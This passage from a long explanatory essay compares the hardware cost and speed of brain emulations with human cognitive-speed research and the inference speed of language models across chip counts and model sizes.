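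If each neuron spikes once a second, the arithmetic for the synapses now takes only about 150 chips. Reading and rewriting the synapses takes 3,200 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, which about 1,000 chips could supply at their advertised rate. Scattered reads may reach only a tenth of that rate, so up to 10,000 chips could be needed. The neurons still have to be updated at every step. At 4 million operations a second each, the top of Zanichelli and colleagues' range, all 86 billion neurons would need about 5,000 chips.

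The emulation needs as much memory as before, because a silent synapse takes up as much space as an active one. It still needs 20,000 chips, and memory capacity is now the limit. Storing each synapse in 10 bytes would reduce the number to 12,500. Keeping the extra records a synapse needs to learn could double the original 16 bytes and raise the number to 40,000. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse neuron, with its synapses, takes 15 to 30 kilobytes. At that size, 86 billion human neurons would need 16,000 to 32,000 H100s, which is within this range. The network of one-byte parameters in the earlier example needed only 1,250 chips.

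#### How fast that many chips could run it

Twenty thousand chips can do four times as much general-purpose arithmetic as simulating the neurons in real time requires, or eight times as much if the program uses two-byte numbers. The chips also need time to exchange spikes, so the top speed is perhaps five times real time.

This is probably optimistic. Suppose that each neuron has five compartments with four two-byte numbers in each. Reading and rewriting these 10,000 times a second would take about 69,000 terabytes a second, slightly more than all 20,000 chips can move. The emulation would then run at about real time, with no memory bandwidth left for the synapses. A program could reduce the traffic by advancing each neuron several steps before moving on to the next, provided that the spikes arriving during those steps had already been computed. Often they would have been, because signals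 take time to cross the brain. In the LineShine run, the average delay was 76 steps.

Adding more chips would not raise the speed indefinitely. At a hundred times real time, each step would last one microsecond, slightly less than a message takes to make a single hop on LineShine's network. Signal delays would again give the chips some extra time, but a brain emulation running a million times faster than a person, like the one Bostrom imagined, would need a very different kind of machine.

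In principle, a well-written emulation that fits on AI chips would run at about human speed or a few times faster, as the hardware balance argument predicts. The Fudan run casts doubt on how soon that would happen. Its GPUs had a similar balance of memory and bandwidth to the H100, and it used simpler neurons and steps ten times longer, yet it ran at least 65 times slower than real time. Older chips and higher firing rates explain part of the gap. Reaching five times real time would require closing the rest with better software and faster links between chips.

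The answer also depends on how often neurons fire. Bostrom's 1998 estimate assumed that about 100 signals a second cross each synapse, which made processing speed the bottleneck. If the true average is closer to one a second, memory is the bottleneck instead.

### What has to come last for an emulation to be slow

Earlier forecasts expected processing power to be the bottleneck instead. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) wrote that computers would very likely have enough storage for an emulation many years before they had enough processing power, so he left storage out of his model. He also noted that a project might succeed earlier if it ran its emulation slower than real time. For example, if computing power per dollar doubled every two years, a project running at a hundredth of real-time speed could start about 13 years sooner than one running at full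 speed.

Sandberg and the 2025 report may both be right, because "storage" can mean different things. A few thousand terabytes of disk space is easy to buy, but getting the same amount of memory fast enough to run a brain simulation requires buying tens of thousands of AI chips.

Sandberg's model also gives a reason why a slow emulation might never be needed. It drew random values for the computing power required, the budget, and the dates when scanning and neuroscience would be ready. Computing power arrived last in 56 per cent of the 100,000 scenarios, and a project willing to run a slow emulation could have gone first. Neuroscience arrived last in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. In these two groups, computers were already powerful enough, often by a wide margin, when the first emulation became possible, so it could run fast from the start. Sandberg described the results as largely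 a product of his own guesses.

Progress since then suggests that hardware will not be the last requirement to be met. LineShine can already run a network the size of a human brain, at least with simple neurons. Scanning is much further behind. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest piece of human brain mapped in enough detail to show its synapses is about one cubic millimetre. People have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of the activity of every cell in a human brain to remain out of reach, so researchers would have to infer how neurons behave from their structure. If this work takes decades, the first emulation would probably have ample hardware available, for the reason Vinge gave in 1993.

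### Hanson's slowest emulation

Hanson's argument favours slow minds more strongly. He argued that slowing an emulation down saves money until memory becomes the main cost. Suppose it costs *M* dollars a day to hold an emulation in memory and *P* dollars a day to do its computing at real time. At *s* times real time, the daily bill is *M* + *s* × *P*, and the two costs are equal when *s* is *M*/*P*. Below that speed, even pausing the emulation while keeping it in memory would save less than half the bill, so Hanson took *M*/*P* as the speed of the slowest emulations worth running.

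His 2015 range, from a hundred-trillionth to a millionth of human speed, assumes that memory and computing prices will keep falling at similar rates, as Grace says they roughly had in the past. At the middle estimate, an emulation running since the Big Bang would have experienced a little over a year.

At such prices, someone with a millionth of the money needed to run an emulation at human speed could still afford to store all of it and run it very slowly. This conclusion depends heavily on cheap storage. An H100 combines memory and arithmetic in one package, so nobody can buy the memory alone. On the figures above, holding the brain takes 20,000 chips, and computing it in real time takes about 5,000. If each cost is proportional to the number of chips, storage and computation cost the same at about four times real time. Running the emulation slower than that on these chips would save little.

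Hanson also counts the cost of storing data but not of moving it. Solid-state drives are much cheaper than AI chips, and 54 drives of 30 terabytes could hold all 1,600 terabytes. If each reads and writes 10 gigabytes a second, moving the synapses' data for one simulated second would take about 6,000 seconds. That is far faster than any speed in Hanson's range, but the emulation would do less than an hour and a half of thinking a year. The drives would also wear out, because each spike can change the synapses it reaches, and the emulation would therefore rewrite all its data about once per simulated second. Drives that survive a few thousand complete rewrites would last for about an hour of thinking.

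Ordinary server memory is a better choice for a buyer who can accept a slower emulation. About 25,000 modules of 64 gigabytes could hold the synapses. At their advertised speed, they could supply the data for one simulated second in 2.5 seconds. If scattered reads reach only a tenth to a third of that speed, this would take 8 to 25 seconds. The neurons' own data, which the program needs at every step, could stay on about 1,000 H100s. This emulation would run at roughly a twentieth of real time, close to the speed of the slow mathematician at the start, with a twentieth as many AI chips. LineShine already combines the two kinds of memory in a similar way, with 512 gigabytes of ordinary memory and 64 gigabytes of fast memory in each node.

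A slow emulation of this sort would cost less to own but more per thought. Dividing Hanson's daily bill by the speed gives the cost of a day's thought, *M*/*s* + *P*, which rises as the emulation slows down. At his slowest economical speed, each thought costs twice as much as the computing alone. Hanson's very slow emulations therefore make sense for someone who wants to keep existing as cheaply as possible. A buyer who wants work done would choose a slow one only if they could not afford the hardware for a fast one, or if memory too slow for a fast one were cheap enough to make up for the wait.

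## Speed and ability in people and other animals

A brain emulation copies a particular brain, so its owner can change how fast it thinks but not how well. Living minds differ in both speed and ability, and psychologists have measured these differences for well over a century. They have compared a person's quick decisions with the same person's slow ones, quick people with slow people, and small-brained species with large-brained ones. These comparisons give different answers, so a result from one can't be used in place of a result from another.

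### The same person deciding quickly or slowly

People who hurry make more mistakes. Heitz (2014) notes in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* that insects, rodents and other primates show the same pattern. Psychologists usually explain it with the diffusion model. The evidence for any decision is noisy, so a mind adds it up over time and responds when the total favours one answer strongly enough.

According to *Task Switching*, two numbers matter most in this model. The drift rate is how quickly evidence for the correct answer builds up on average. The threshold is how much evidence the mind waits for before answering, which psychologists treat as a measure of caution. Someone who raises their threshold answers more slowly and makes fewer mistakes.

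*Regulation of the decision threshold by the locus coeruleus* describes an experiment with 32 rats. Lights flashed on a rat's left and right, and the rat poked its nose into a port on one side to get a reward. Each flash had a 75 per cent chance of appearing on the rewarded side, and the rat could answer whenever it liked. In a worked example based on this experiment, a perfect counter answers as soon as one side is ahead by a fixed number of flashes.

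| Lead the counter waits for | Average flashes seen | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 flash | 1 | 75% |
| 2 flashes | 3.2 | 90% |
| 3 flashes | 5.6 | 96.4% |
| 4 flashes | 7.8 | 98.8% |

Each step up takes a little over two more flashes, but the gain in accuracy shrinks from 15 percentage points to about 6 and then to about 2. The real rats took about a second to answer and were right 75.8 per cent of the time, roughly what the counter would get from the first flash alone. Most rats were more accurate when they waited longer.

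Whether waiting helps depends on the drift rate. If each flash were equally likely to appear on either side, the counter would be right half the time, however many it counted. If each flash appeared on the correct side 90 per cent of the time, the counter would be as accurate after one flash as it is after about three of the weaker ones. So a mind can become more accurate by waiting, but one that gets more from each piece of evidence is both faster and more accurate.

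The rats' task is also simpler than most problems that call for a capable mind. The flashes contain the answer, and the rat only has to watch enough of them. The diffusion model doesn't explain how someone thinks of a new idea, so the trade-off between speed and accuracy is only part of the trade-off between speed and quality.

### Quick reactions and high test scores

If quick people are also cleverer, speed and quality of thought may have a common cause. *Binet's Error* describes a theory from the 1970s that makes this claim by comparing people to computers. In this theory, everyone runs roughly the same mental program, but some people have a faster processor, which helps them with every kind of problem. If this were right, running a digital mind faster might make it more intelligent.

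In 1926, the psychologist Edward Thorndike and his colleagues advised that rigorous tests should measure separately how quickly people solve problems and how hard the problems are (quoted in Tatel, Tidler and Ackerman, 2022, *Process differences as a function of test modifications*). Researchers have since done this by comparing test scores with reaction times on tasks so easy that almost nobody makes a mistake.

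*Intelligence and speed of information-processing* (Sheppard and Vernon, 2008) is the largest review, combining 172 studies with 53,542 participants. The correlations between intelligence scores and reaction times ranged from −0.22 for pressing a button when a single signal appears to −0.40 for choosing among eight buttons, according to *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age* (Der and Deary, 2017). They are negative because people with higher scores tended to have shorter reaction times. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences in one measure that go along with differences in the other, which is about 5 per cent for −0.22 and 16 per cent for −0.40.

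Many such studies tested students, whose scores are mostly high and close together. According to The Psychologist, this makes the correlations look weaker than they are in the whole population. Der and Deary avoided the problem by testing 2,196 people from a representative sample of the Glasgow area. In the harder of their two reaction tasks, participants pressed whichever of four keys matched the digit on a screen.

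| Age | People | Average four-choice reaction time | Correlation with test score, one signal | Correlation with test score, four choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 714 | 539 milliseconds | −0.27 | −0.44 |
| 50 | 813 | 623 milliseconds | −0.30 | −0.47 |
| 69 | 669 | 729 milliseconds | −0.32 | −0.53 |

Combining all three ages gives a correlation of −0.58 for four choices, stronger than at any single age. This is misleading because older people are slower and also score lower, so age alone produces part of the correlation.

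The correlations are real, but they involve small differences in speed. Based on the figures for 30-year-olds, someone who scores better than about five in six of their peers would press the right key about 32 milliseconds sooner than average, which is 6 per cent faster. Digital minds could differ in speed by factors of thousands, and it would be rash to extrapolate that far from a 6 per cent difference.

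The test's time limit may also exaggerate the connection. Der and Deary's participants had ten minutes to answer 65 questions, so a quick person could score higher just by reaching more of them. Gonthier (2023), in *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded*, warns that time limits can inflate a test's correlations with other timed measures in this way.

Another measure, inspection time, does not require quick responses. A participant briefly sees two vertical lines and says which is longer. Inspection time is the shortest exposure at which the participant is nearly always right. A review of 92 studies, cited in *How Do People Perform an Inspection Time Task*, found an average correlation with IQ of −0.30, or −0.51 after correcting for unreliable tests and narrow samples. Ritchie, Tucker-Drob and Deary (2014), in *A strong link between speed of visual discrimination and cognitive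 ageing*, found a correlation of similar size, 0.46, between intelligence and performance on the task in 628 people in their seventies.

#### Speed or efficiency

These correlations don't explain why quick people tend to score higher. Weigard, Molloy and colleagues (2026), in *The diffusion model's drift rate parameter primarily reflects efficiency*, tested the faster-processor theory with a variant of the diffusion model in which evidence for the right answer and evidence for the wrong answer build up separately and race to the threshold. The average of the two rates measures how fast a person gathers evidence of any kind, and the difference between them measures efficiency, meaning how well the person picks out the evidence that matters.

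About 1,070 adults and more than 9,000 children aged nine and ten watched a series of pictures and said whether each one matched a target or, in a harder version, the picture shown two places earlier. In the model fitted to their results, efficiency explained between 5 and 21 per cent of the differences in general ability, depending on the sample and the version, while speed explained less than 1 per cent.

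These numbers depend on the model that produced them being right, although it fitted the data well. Other researchers also interpret the drift rate differently. For example, *The common factor of executive functions* treats it as the speed at which people take in information. This disagreement is partly about terminology, but the race model gives a reason to prefer "efficiency", because a person who gathered all evidence twice as fast would reach the wrong answer sooner as well as the right one.

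A faster chip would speed up a digital mind's good and bad reasoning equally, so the mind would make the same mistakes in less time. Studies of training also count against the faster-processor theory. Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023) note in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* that people who practise until they respond more quickly do not get better at tests they haven't practised.

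### Faster on easy questions, slower on hard ones

Schirner and colleagues began with 1,176 young adults who had taken a test of 24 visual puzzles. In each puzzle, the participant works out the rules behind a pattern and chooses the missing piece. The puzzles get harder, there is no time limit, and the test stops after five wrong answers in a row. Participants who solved more puzzles tended to take longer on the ones they got right, with a correlation of 0.72.

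That figure is partly an artefact, because strong participants reach harder puzzles, which take longer. The researchers therefore compared participants on each puzzle separately. People with higher general ability found the right answer faster on the first eight puzzles but were slower on the other sixteen.

Lucky guesses could explain some of the reversal, because the comparison used only correct answers, and a weak participant who gets a hard puzzle right may have guessed quickly. But Gonthier's review of earlier work on such tests found a similar pattern, with able and motivated people spending much more time on difficult problems than on easy ones. They probably have more steps to try, and they spend some of the extra time checking the answer.

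To look for a cause in the brain, Schirner and colleagues built computer models of 650 of the participants. Each model had 379 brain regions, connected according to scans of that person's brain. They adjusted the balance between excitation and inhibition in each connection until activity in the model's regions rose and fell together as much as it did in the person's brain. They then connected each model to a small simulated circuit that chooses between two options. The circuit gathered evidence for longer and made fewer mistakes when its inputs were closely synchronised than when they were not.

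This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it in real people is weak. Among the 650 individuals, the correlation between synchronised activity and the time taken to solve puzzles was only 0.13, which accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation in solving time. Overall synchrony had almost no correlation with general ability. The much stronger correlations reported, such as 0.77, come from averages over groups of people, which hide most of the variation between individuals.

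The behavioural finding is better supported than the brain model, and it helps explain why the correlations with reaction time are modest. Simple reaction tasks resemble the first few puzzles, which don't require anyone to hold several ideas in mind. Someone who chose employees or digital minds by their speed on such tasks would learn little about how well they would solve a problem that takes an afternoon.

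### What extra time buys in an exam

If slow, careful thinking produces better answers on hard problems, giving people more time might make up for lower ability. Mandinach, Bridgeman and colleagues tested this in *The Impact of Extended Time on SAT Test Performance* (2005) with 1,929 American students preparing for the SAT, a college admissions exam. They randomly assigned students to standard time, time and a half, or double time, then grouped them by their scores on an earlier exam.

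Among students without learning disabilities, the middle group scored about 43 points higher in maths when given 50% more time. That is about 0.4 of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread. The weakest group gained nothing, averaging raw scores of 15.2 in the standard time and 14.9 with extra time. Mandinach and colleagues concluded that extra time does not help students who don't know how to solve the problem. The middle group gained less in the verbal section, about 29 points, perhaps because extra time doesn't help students with words they don't know.

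Double time was no better than time and a half for the middle and top groups. Many students didn't use all of it. With an hour available for each section, they spent an average of 34 to 41 minutes. Students with double time also had to divide the time between sections themselves, which may have lowered their scores.

In a much larger experiment, reported in Science News' *Extra Time, Math, and the SAT*, researchers gave about 100,000 students an extra section with the same time limit but varied the number of questions between students. They estimated that 50 per cent more time would raise the strongest maths students' scores by almost 35 points and weaker students' scores by less. Verbal scores showed no clear benefit. The two experiments differ on whether the middle or the top group gains most, but in both, extra time helped the lowest-scoring students least.

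In a study of fourth- and eighth-grade pupils who qualified for extra time because of a disability, most used none of it, and most of those who did use it gained no points, according to Teachers College, Columbia University.

Time limits can also lower the scores of people who have plenty of time. Gonthier gave 295 French university students 18 puzzles from Raven's matrices, a standard reasoning test like the one Schirner and colleagues used. One group had no time limit, one had 20 minutes and one had 10. Students without a limit took 12 minutes on average, so 20 minutes was enough for almost everyone. Yet the 20-minute group finished in about 10 minutes, scored about a third of a standard deviation lower and was less confident. The 10-minute group finished in 8 minutes and scored slightly lower still. Very few students in either timed group ran out of time, so most of the drop in scores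 came from how they worked.

This effect is unlikely to carry over to a digital mind that runs slowly. Gonthier's students knew they were being timed and changed their behaviour. An emulation running at a tenth of real time would not notice that it was slow unless it could see an ordinary clock, though a tight outside deadline might affect it as it affects a student.

People therefore differ from the chess programs of the 1990s, which kept finding better moves as they got more time. *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off* predicts that performance levels off once a person works slowly enough, which fits with exam candidates stopping when they run out of ideas. But an exam lasts only a few hours. Someone with a year could learn the missing methods, so these studies probably understate how much a person's work can improve given a very long time.

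### Ten bits a second

Even the quickest person is slow next to a computer. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that all human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits of information a second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

The figure is the logarithm of the number of different things a person could have done in a given time. A fast typist copying a text produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 letters a second. Each letter carries only about one bit, because a reader of English can often guess the next letter, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second. A typist copying random letters slows down sharply. Other activities give similar rates.

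| Activity | How much information | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing a text | 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Giving a talk | 160 words a minute | 13 |
| Memorising a scrambled Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 12 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits in 12.7 seconds | 18 |
| Memorising a string of ones and zeros | 1,467 bits in 5 minutes | 5 |

The last three figures come from record-level performances, so ordinary people would be slower. The cube and the cards help show that finger speed isn't the limit, since the contestants only had to look and remember.

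A single neuron in the cortex can send about 10 bits of information a second, as much as the whole person, and the six million colour-sensing cells in one eye can send about 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister think much of the gap between the eye and the whole person arises because the senses work in parallel, while we follow only one line of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Why thought has to be serial is still a mystery. Zheng and Meister suggest that early brains evolved to steer one body along one path, so they did not need a second train of thought. They also point out that the front part of the human cortex has enough neurons for 5,000 fruit flies.

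A brain has enormous throughput but uses most of it to support one slow line of thought, whereas a computer can run many copies of a digital mind on different tasks.

#### Objections to the estimate

People often feel that they take in far more than 10 bits a second, but Zheng and Meister argue that this is mostly an illusion. Vision is sharp only near the centre of the gaze, and dinner guests who close their eyes can describe surprisingly little of the room. They also consider an old report of a person with photographic memory, which would imply about 100 bits a second. No one has published a supporting study since, and a tenfold exception would be small next to a gap of many millions.

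Two other neuroscientists, Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, raised a more serious objection in 2025. They argued that the figure covers deliberate tasks and leaves out the constant adjustments people make without thinking, such as keeping their balance or correcting their grip on a slipping cup. Counting these would raise the total considerably. The objection matters for a robot that has to walk, but much less for a digital mind doing office work.

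Bits per second measures how much a person does, not how well they do it. A chess player who spends three minutes choosing among 35 legal moves produces about 5 bits, or 0.03 bits a second. The typist produces information about 350 times as fast, yet choosing the move may be much harder. The estimate therefore shows that human output is slow, but not whether a faster mind would have to be less capable.

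#### How much a person can learn

The estimate bears on how much memory a mind needs, which is a measure of quality in the argument from hardware balance. A person who took in 10 bits every second for 100 years, without sleeping, would receive less than 4 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister add at most 0.8 gigabytes for everything the genome could specify. The total of under 5 gigabytes is about a ten-thousandth of the 50 terabytes that they think the synapses could hold, and one H100 has enough memory to hold it sixteen times.

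This supports Byrnes, who first put a person's knowledge at about 10 gigabytes, against Cannell, who thought that a capable mind needs much more. But Kim Peek, the case that made Byrnes more cautious, is hard to reconcile with a limit of 10 bits a second. Peek reportedly memorised 9,000 books. At one bit per letter, a book of 100,000 words holds about 500,000 bits and would take 14 hours to memorise at that rate, so 9,000 books would take 14 years without a break. Either Peek remembered much less than people say, or some people can exceed the limit by a wide margin.

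The bound also counts only information from outside. People spend years working out the consequences of what they have learned, and remembering the results saves them from doing the work again. A digital mind with only 5 gigabytes might have to rederive many of these results each time it needed them. It could be as capable as a larger mind but slower, the opposite of what the hardware argument predicts.

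### Small, fast brains and large, slow ones

Brain size varies far more between species than between people. Cannell thinks that smaller animals generally have faster brains, although he calls the trade-off complex. He also thinks that size usually matters more than speed for predicting what will happen in the world, because a fast learner with a tiny memory cannot keep what it has learned and has to use its computing power to relearn the same things.

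One reason to expect small brains to be faster is that signals have less distance to travel. At 10 metres a second, a plausible speed for a moderately thick nerve fibre, a signal takes about 1 millisecond to cross a mouse's brain and about 14 to cross a person's. Large brains reduce this delay by using thicker, faster fibres and doing more processing locally, but they can't remove it.

There are better data on vision. The flicker fusion rate is the rate above which an animal sees a flashing light as steady. In 2013 the zoologist Kevin Healy and colleagues compared 34 species of vertebrates and found higher rates in species with smaller bodies and faster metabolisms. The rates ranged from about 14 flashes a second in the European eel to about 120 in a ground squirrel. The rate is about 60 in people and about 80 in dogs. Some flies, which the study did not include, reach about 250.

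Small animals do tend to see faster, but that doesn't mean they decide faster. Flicker tests measure only the eye and the first stages of vision. By Zheng and Meister's measure, a fly's behaviour may be no faster than a person's. They found no earlier estimate for a whole fly, so they made a rough one of 0.62 bits a second from published measurements of how a tethered fly steers when the scene around it turns. A single neuron in the fly's visual system carries about a hundred times as much information about the same movement. Steering in one direction is only part of what a fly does, and a free fly may do better.

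#### Does size predict ability?

The other half of Cannell's view has some support. In 2014 the anthropologist Evan MacLean and colleagues gave two tests of self-control to 567 animals from 36 species, mostly birds and mammals. In one, the animal first learned to get food from the open end of an opaque tube. The researchers then swapped in a transparent tube, so the animal had to resist reaching straight for the food it could see. This test is relevant here because the quick response is wrong. Species with larger brains did better, and absolute brain size was a better predictor than brain size relative to the body.

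Several exceptions show that brain size alone is too crude a predictor of ability. In later tests with the same tube, ravens did about as well as chimpanzees, although a raven's brain weighs about 15 grams and a chimpanzee's nearly 400. Birds pack neurons much more densely than mammals do, which explains part of this result, but a raven still has only about a tenth as many neurons as a chimpanzee.

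An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. Its cortex has about 6 billion, compared with 16 billion in a person's. The number of neurons in the cortex therefore seems a better measure of ability than the total, but the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion there. The whale may be an exception or just poorly understood, since nobody has a good way to test its reasoning.

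A dog has about half a billion neurons in its cortex, about a thirtieth as many as a person, and its eyes are about a third faster. Dogs are much less intelligent than people, as one would expect if the number of neurons mattered more than speed. But the difference in speed is much too small to test Vinge's thought experiment about a dog's mind run at very high speed.

Among people, brain size is not clearly a better predictor of ability than speed. Brain-scan studies usually find a correlation of about 0.2 to 0.3 between brain volume and test scores, which is no stronger than the correlations with reaction time. AI Impacts' *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* (2017) lists brain size in people and in other animals as possible evidence about how much more ability extra hardware would bring. The evidence from people and the evidence from other animals suggest different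 answers. Perhaps brain size matters greatly over a thousandfold range but only a little over the narrow range among people, where differences in wiring and upbringing have more influence.

#### A chimpanzee that beat students

An animal with a smaller brain can outperform humans on some fast tasks. In 2007 the primatologists Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that a young chimpanzee named Ayumu had beaten university students at a memory game. Five numerals appeared on a touch screen, then white squares covered them, and the player had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. Ayumu and the students both succeeded about 80 per cent of the time when the numerals were visible for about two-thirds of a second. When they were visible for only a fifth of a second, too short a time for the eyes to move from one to another, Ayumu's success rate hardly changed but the students'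 fell to about 40 per cent.

Ayumu had practised the game for a long time and the students had not, so his result may not show that a chimpanzee, with about a third as many neurons as a person, is faster and better at it. In 2009 the psychologists Alan Silberberg and David Kearns trained two people on the same task until they did as well as Ayumu. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson reported a similar result a year later. Only one chimpanzee has done this well and only a handful of people have been trained, so nobody can say which species is better at the game.

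The criticism still allows a weaker claim, that with practice a brain a third of the size can match a human one on a task that depends on a single glance. The player has to remember only the order of five numerals, about 7 bits, so the game tests how quickly they can take in a scene and involves very little reasoning.

### Why a larger brain need not be slower

These comparisons share a weakness as evidence about digital minds. The hardware argument assumes a fixed chip, on which a larger network runs more slowly. But in a brain, as Cannell explains, a synapse both stores information and computes, so an animal with twice as many synapses also has twice as much computing power. A person has 86 billion neurons and a mouse has 70 million, a more than thousandfold difference, yet signals take only about 14 times as long to cross the human brain, or less if its fibres are thicker.

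The main trade-offs in evolving a larger brain were a greater need for food and a longer childhood, rather than lower speed. The pattern across species therefore supports the idea that size matters for ability, but it is poor evidence for how steeply speed falls as a digital mind grows. Differences between people are also poor evidence for this. A person with quick reactions does not simply have a sped-up average brain, and nobody could make them slower but cleverer by moving resources from speed to intelligence.

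Only the comparison within one person holds the brain fixed. More time improves the person's performance, but the gains soon stop if they lack the right methods. This comparison can't show how the same person would perform with half as many neurons running twice as fast, because nobody can rebuild a brain that way. Engineers can make the equivalent comparison with language models by running large and small ones on the same chip.

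## How fast language models of different sizes can run

People often assume that a language model of any size must think vastly faster than a person. A modern chip's clock ticks about a billion times a second, while neurons typically fire one to a hundred times a second, so the chip seems at least ten million times faster. In a 2025 book about the dangers of AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares concluded that human-quality thinking could run 10,000 times faster on a machine, even if the machine needed 1,000 operations to do the work of a single neural spike.

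### From clock ticks to tokens

Erdil's 2024 post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains why this advantage mostly disappears in practice. Its timings are for Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100.

1. A clock tick lasts about a nanosecond, but the chip can do nothing useful in so short a time. Fetching data from the nearest cache takes about 30 ticks, and from the next one 200 to 350.
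2. Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of matrix multiplications, in which the chip multiplies and adds large grids of numbers. With all the delays and the time needed to start the job, even the smallest one takes about 4.5 microseconds, or some 6,000 ticks.
3. A matrix multiplication large enough to keep the arithmetic units busy takes at least 100 microseconds.
4. A typical large model has about 100 layers, and each needs at least two multiplications in sequence. That makes 200 multiplications, which take 20 milliseconds.
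5. Each token needs the one before it, so the model can write about 50 tokens a second for any one user.

The model writes 50 tokens a second on a chip that is working efficiently, but an operator willing to use chips inefficiently can run it faster. If each of the 200 multiplications took the minimum 4.5 microseconds, a pass would take 0.9 milliseconds and the model would write about 1,100 tokens a second. Making the multiplications that small requires splitting the model across many chips, which adds other delays.

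Erdil also wrote that there is "no meaningful sense" in which today's models think faster than people. By his estimate, the brain has enough computing power to run a language model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. But this compares throughput, and no person writes thousands of words a second. Whether models have a higher serial speed than people depends on how one measures thought. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt used an estimate of 380 words a minute for human thinking, or about eight tokens a second, which makes a model at 50 tokens a second six times faster than a person. The research behind that estimate also found that people think in fragments, and that spelling the fragments out as full sentences would give about 4,200 words a minute, or some 90 tokens a second, which is faster than the model. The comparisons below use eight tokens a second as the human pace, which could overstate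 the models' relative speed by a factor of ten.

An engineer who works on AI chips defended part of the clock-speed claim in the comments on Erdil's post. In principle, a company could build hardware with a separate multiplier for every parameter. For a model with 175 billion parameters, that would take about 310,000 times as many multipliers as an H100 has, and the engineer thought such a machine could run a million times faster than a brain. Erdil replied that a machine with as many multipliers as a brain has synapses would be about a kilometre across, so even light could cross it only 300,000 times a second. The engineer answered that the machine could consist of thousands of chips that pass results along, but conceded that no one would build it, because slower machines that share their hardware between tasks are more profitable. The clock-speed claim may be true of what is physically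 possible, but it greatly overestimates the speed of the hardware that companies buy.

### Time per token on one chip

A year later, *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) replaced the rough estimate with a set of formulas. The simplest is for a model that fits on one chip. In each pass, the chip reads all the parameters from memory once and does the arithmetic separately for each user. Suppose the model has *N* parameters of *p* bytes each, and the chip has a memory bandwidth of *B* bytes a second, does *C* operations a second and serves *b* users at once.

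- Reading the parameters takes *p* × *N* / *B* seconds.
- The arithmetic takes 2 × *N* × *b* / *C* seconds, at two operations per parameter for each user.
- The chip can read and calculate at the same time, so the time per token is whichever of these is longer.

Adding users slows nobody down until the two times are equal, at *b* = *p* × *C* / (2 × *B*). Beyond that, each added user slows everyone else without making tokens cheaper, so an operator with more customers is better off sending the extra ones to another chip.

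The smallest version of Meta's Llama 3 has 8 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 16 gigabytes, which an H100 chip reads from memory in 4.8 milliseconds. Each read lets it generate one token for every user. The arithmetic for one user's token takes 16 microseconds, so with about 300 users the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, and each user gets about 210 tokens a second. With 30 users, each still gets 210, but the arithmetic units are idle 90 per cent of the time. With 600 users, each gets 105.

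The number of parameters cancels out of the formula for *b*, so the best number of users is about 300 for a model of any size. But the time per token grows in proportion to size. A model that fills an H100 writes about 42 tokens a second, a fifth of the small model's speed. That is still five times the human pace, which matches the prediction from hardware balance for a mind that fits on one chip.

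Long conversations change this calculation, because the chip also has to read each user's working data for every token. Erdil's example is Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters that take up 244 gigabytes. After 100,000 tokens of conversation, one user's working data takes up 36 gigabytes. With more than seven such users, the hardware spends more time reading working data than parameters, and sharing it among more users no longer helps, because each adds their own working data. At a rent of $2 an hour for each H100, reading the working data alone costs about $6 per million tokens. DeepSeek-V3 needs only about a sixth as much working data per token of conversation, but does more arithmetic to compensate. A mind that uses more working data is therefore slower or more expensive, even with the same number of parameters.

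### Why adding chips stops helping

Splitting a model across several chips shortens the reading time, but the chips must combine their partial results after every matrix multiplication, and each layer of a standard model has four of these in sequence. Erdil assumes that engineers split each matrix by both rows and columns. With 100 chips in a 10-by-10 grid, each chip then shares results with the nine others in its row. If those ten chips are linked in a ring, adding up the partial results takes nine hops and distributing the total takes another nine, at about one microsecond per hop.

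For *G* chips, a model with *L* layers and a hop time of *t*, the time per token is:

*p* × *N* / (*G* × *B*) + 8 × *L* × *t* × (√*G* − 1)

As the operator adds chips, the first part, the reading time, falls and the second part, the network delay, rises. The table applies the formula to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which has 80 layers, running on H100s with two-byte parameters.

| Chips | Reading (milliseconds) | Network delay (milliseconds) | Tokens a second |
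|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.2 | 0.3 | 47 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 162 |
| 400 | 0.1 | 12.2 | 81 |

The model's top speed on this hardware is 235 tokens a second, which it reaches with 26 chips. The speeds in the last rows are too low, because engineers would link hundreds of chips in a branching tree, which needs fewer hops than a ring, though each new branch would still add delay.

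At the best number of chips, the time per token is roughly 3 × (4 × *L* × *t*)^(2/3) × (*p* × *N* / *B*)^(1/3).

- Speed rises with the cube root of memory bandwidth. Doubling the bandwidth makes a model only about 26 per cent faster, and doubling its speed takes eight times the bandwidth.
- Speed falls with the square root of the number of parameters. The parameters enter the formula as a cube root, and larger models also have more layers. In a well-known series of models from 2022, the number of layers grew with the fourth root of the number of parameters. Raising that to the power of two-thirds gives a sixth root, and a sixth root times a cube root is a square root.

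If the operator uses the best number of chips for each model, a model four times as large runs at half the speed, and a model a hundred times as large runs at a tenth of the speed. On a single chip, the model four times as large would run at a quarter of the speed. Speed therefore falls more slowly with size than the reading time alone suggests.

### Predictions and measured speeds

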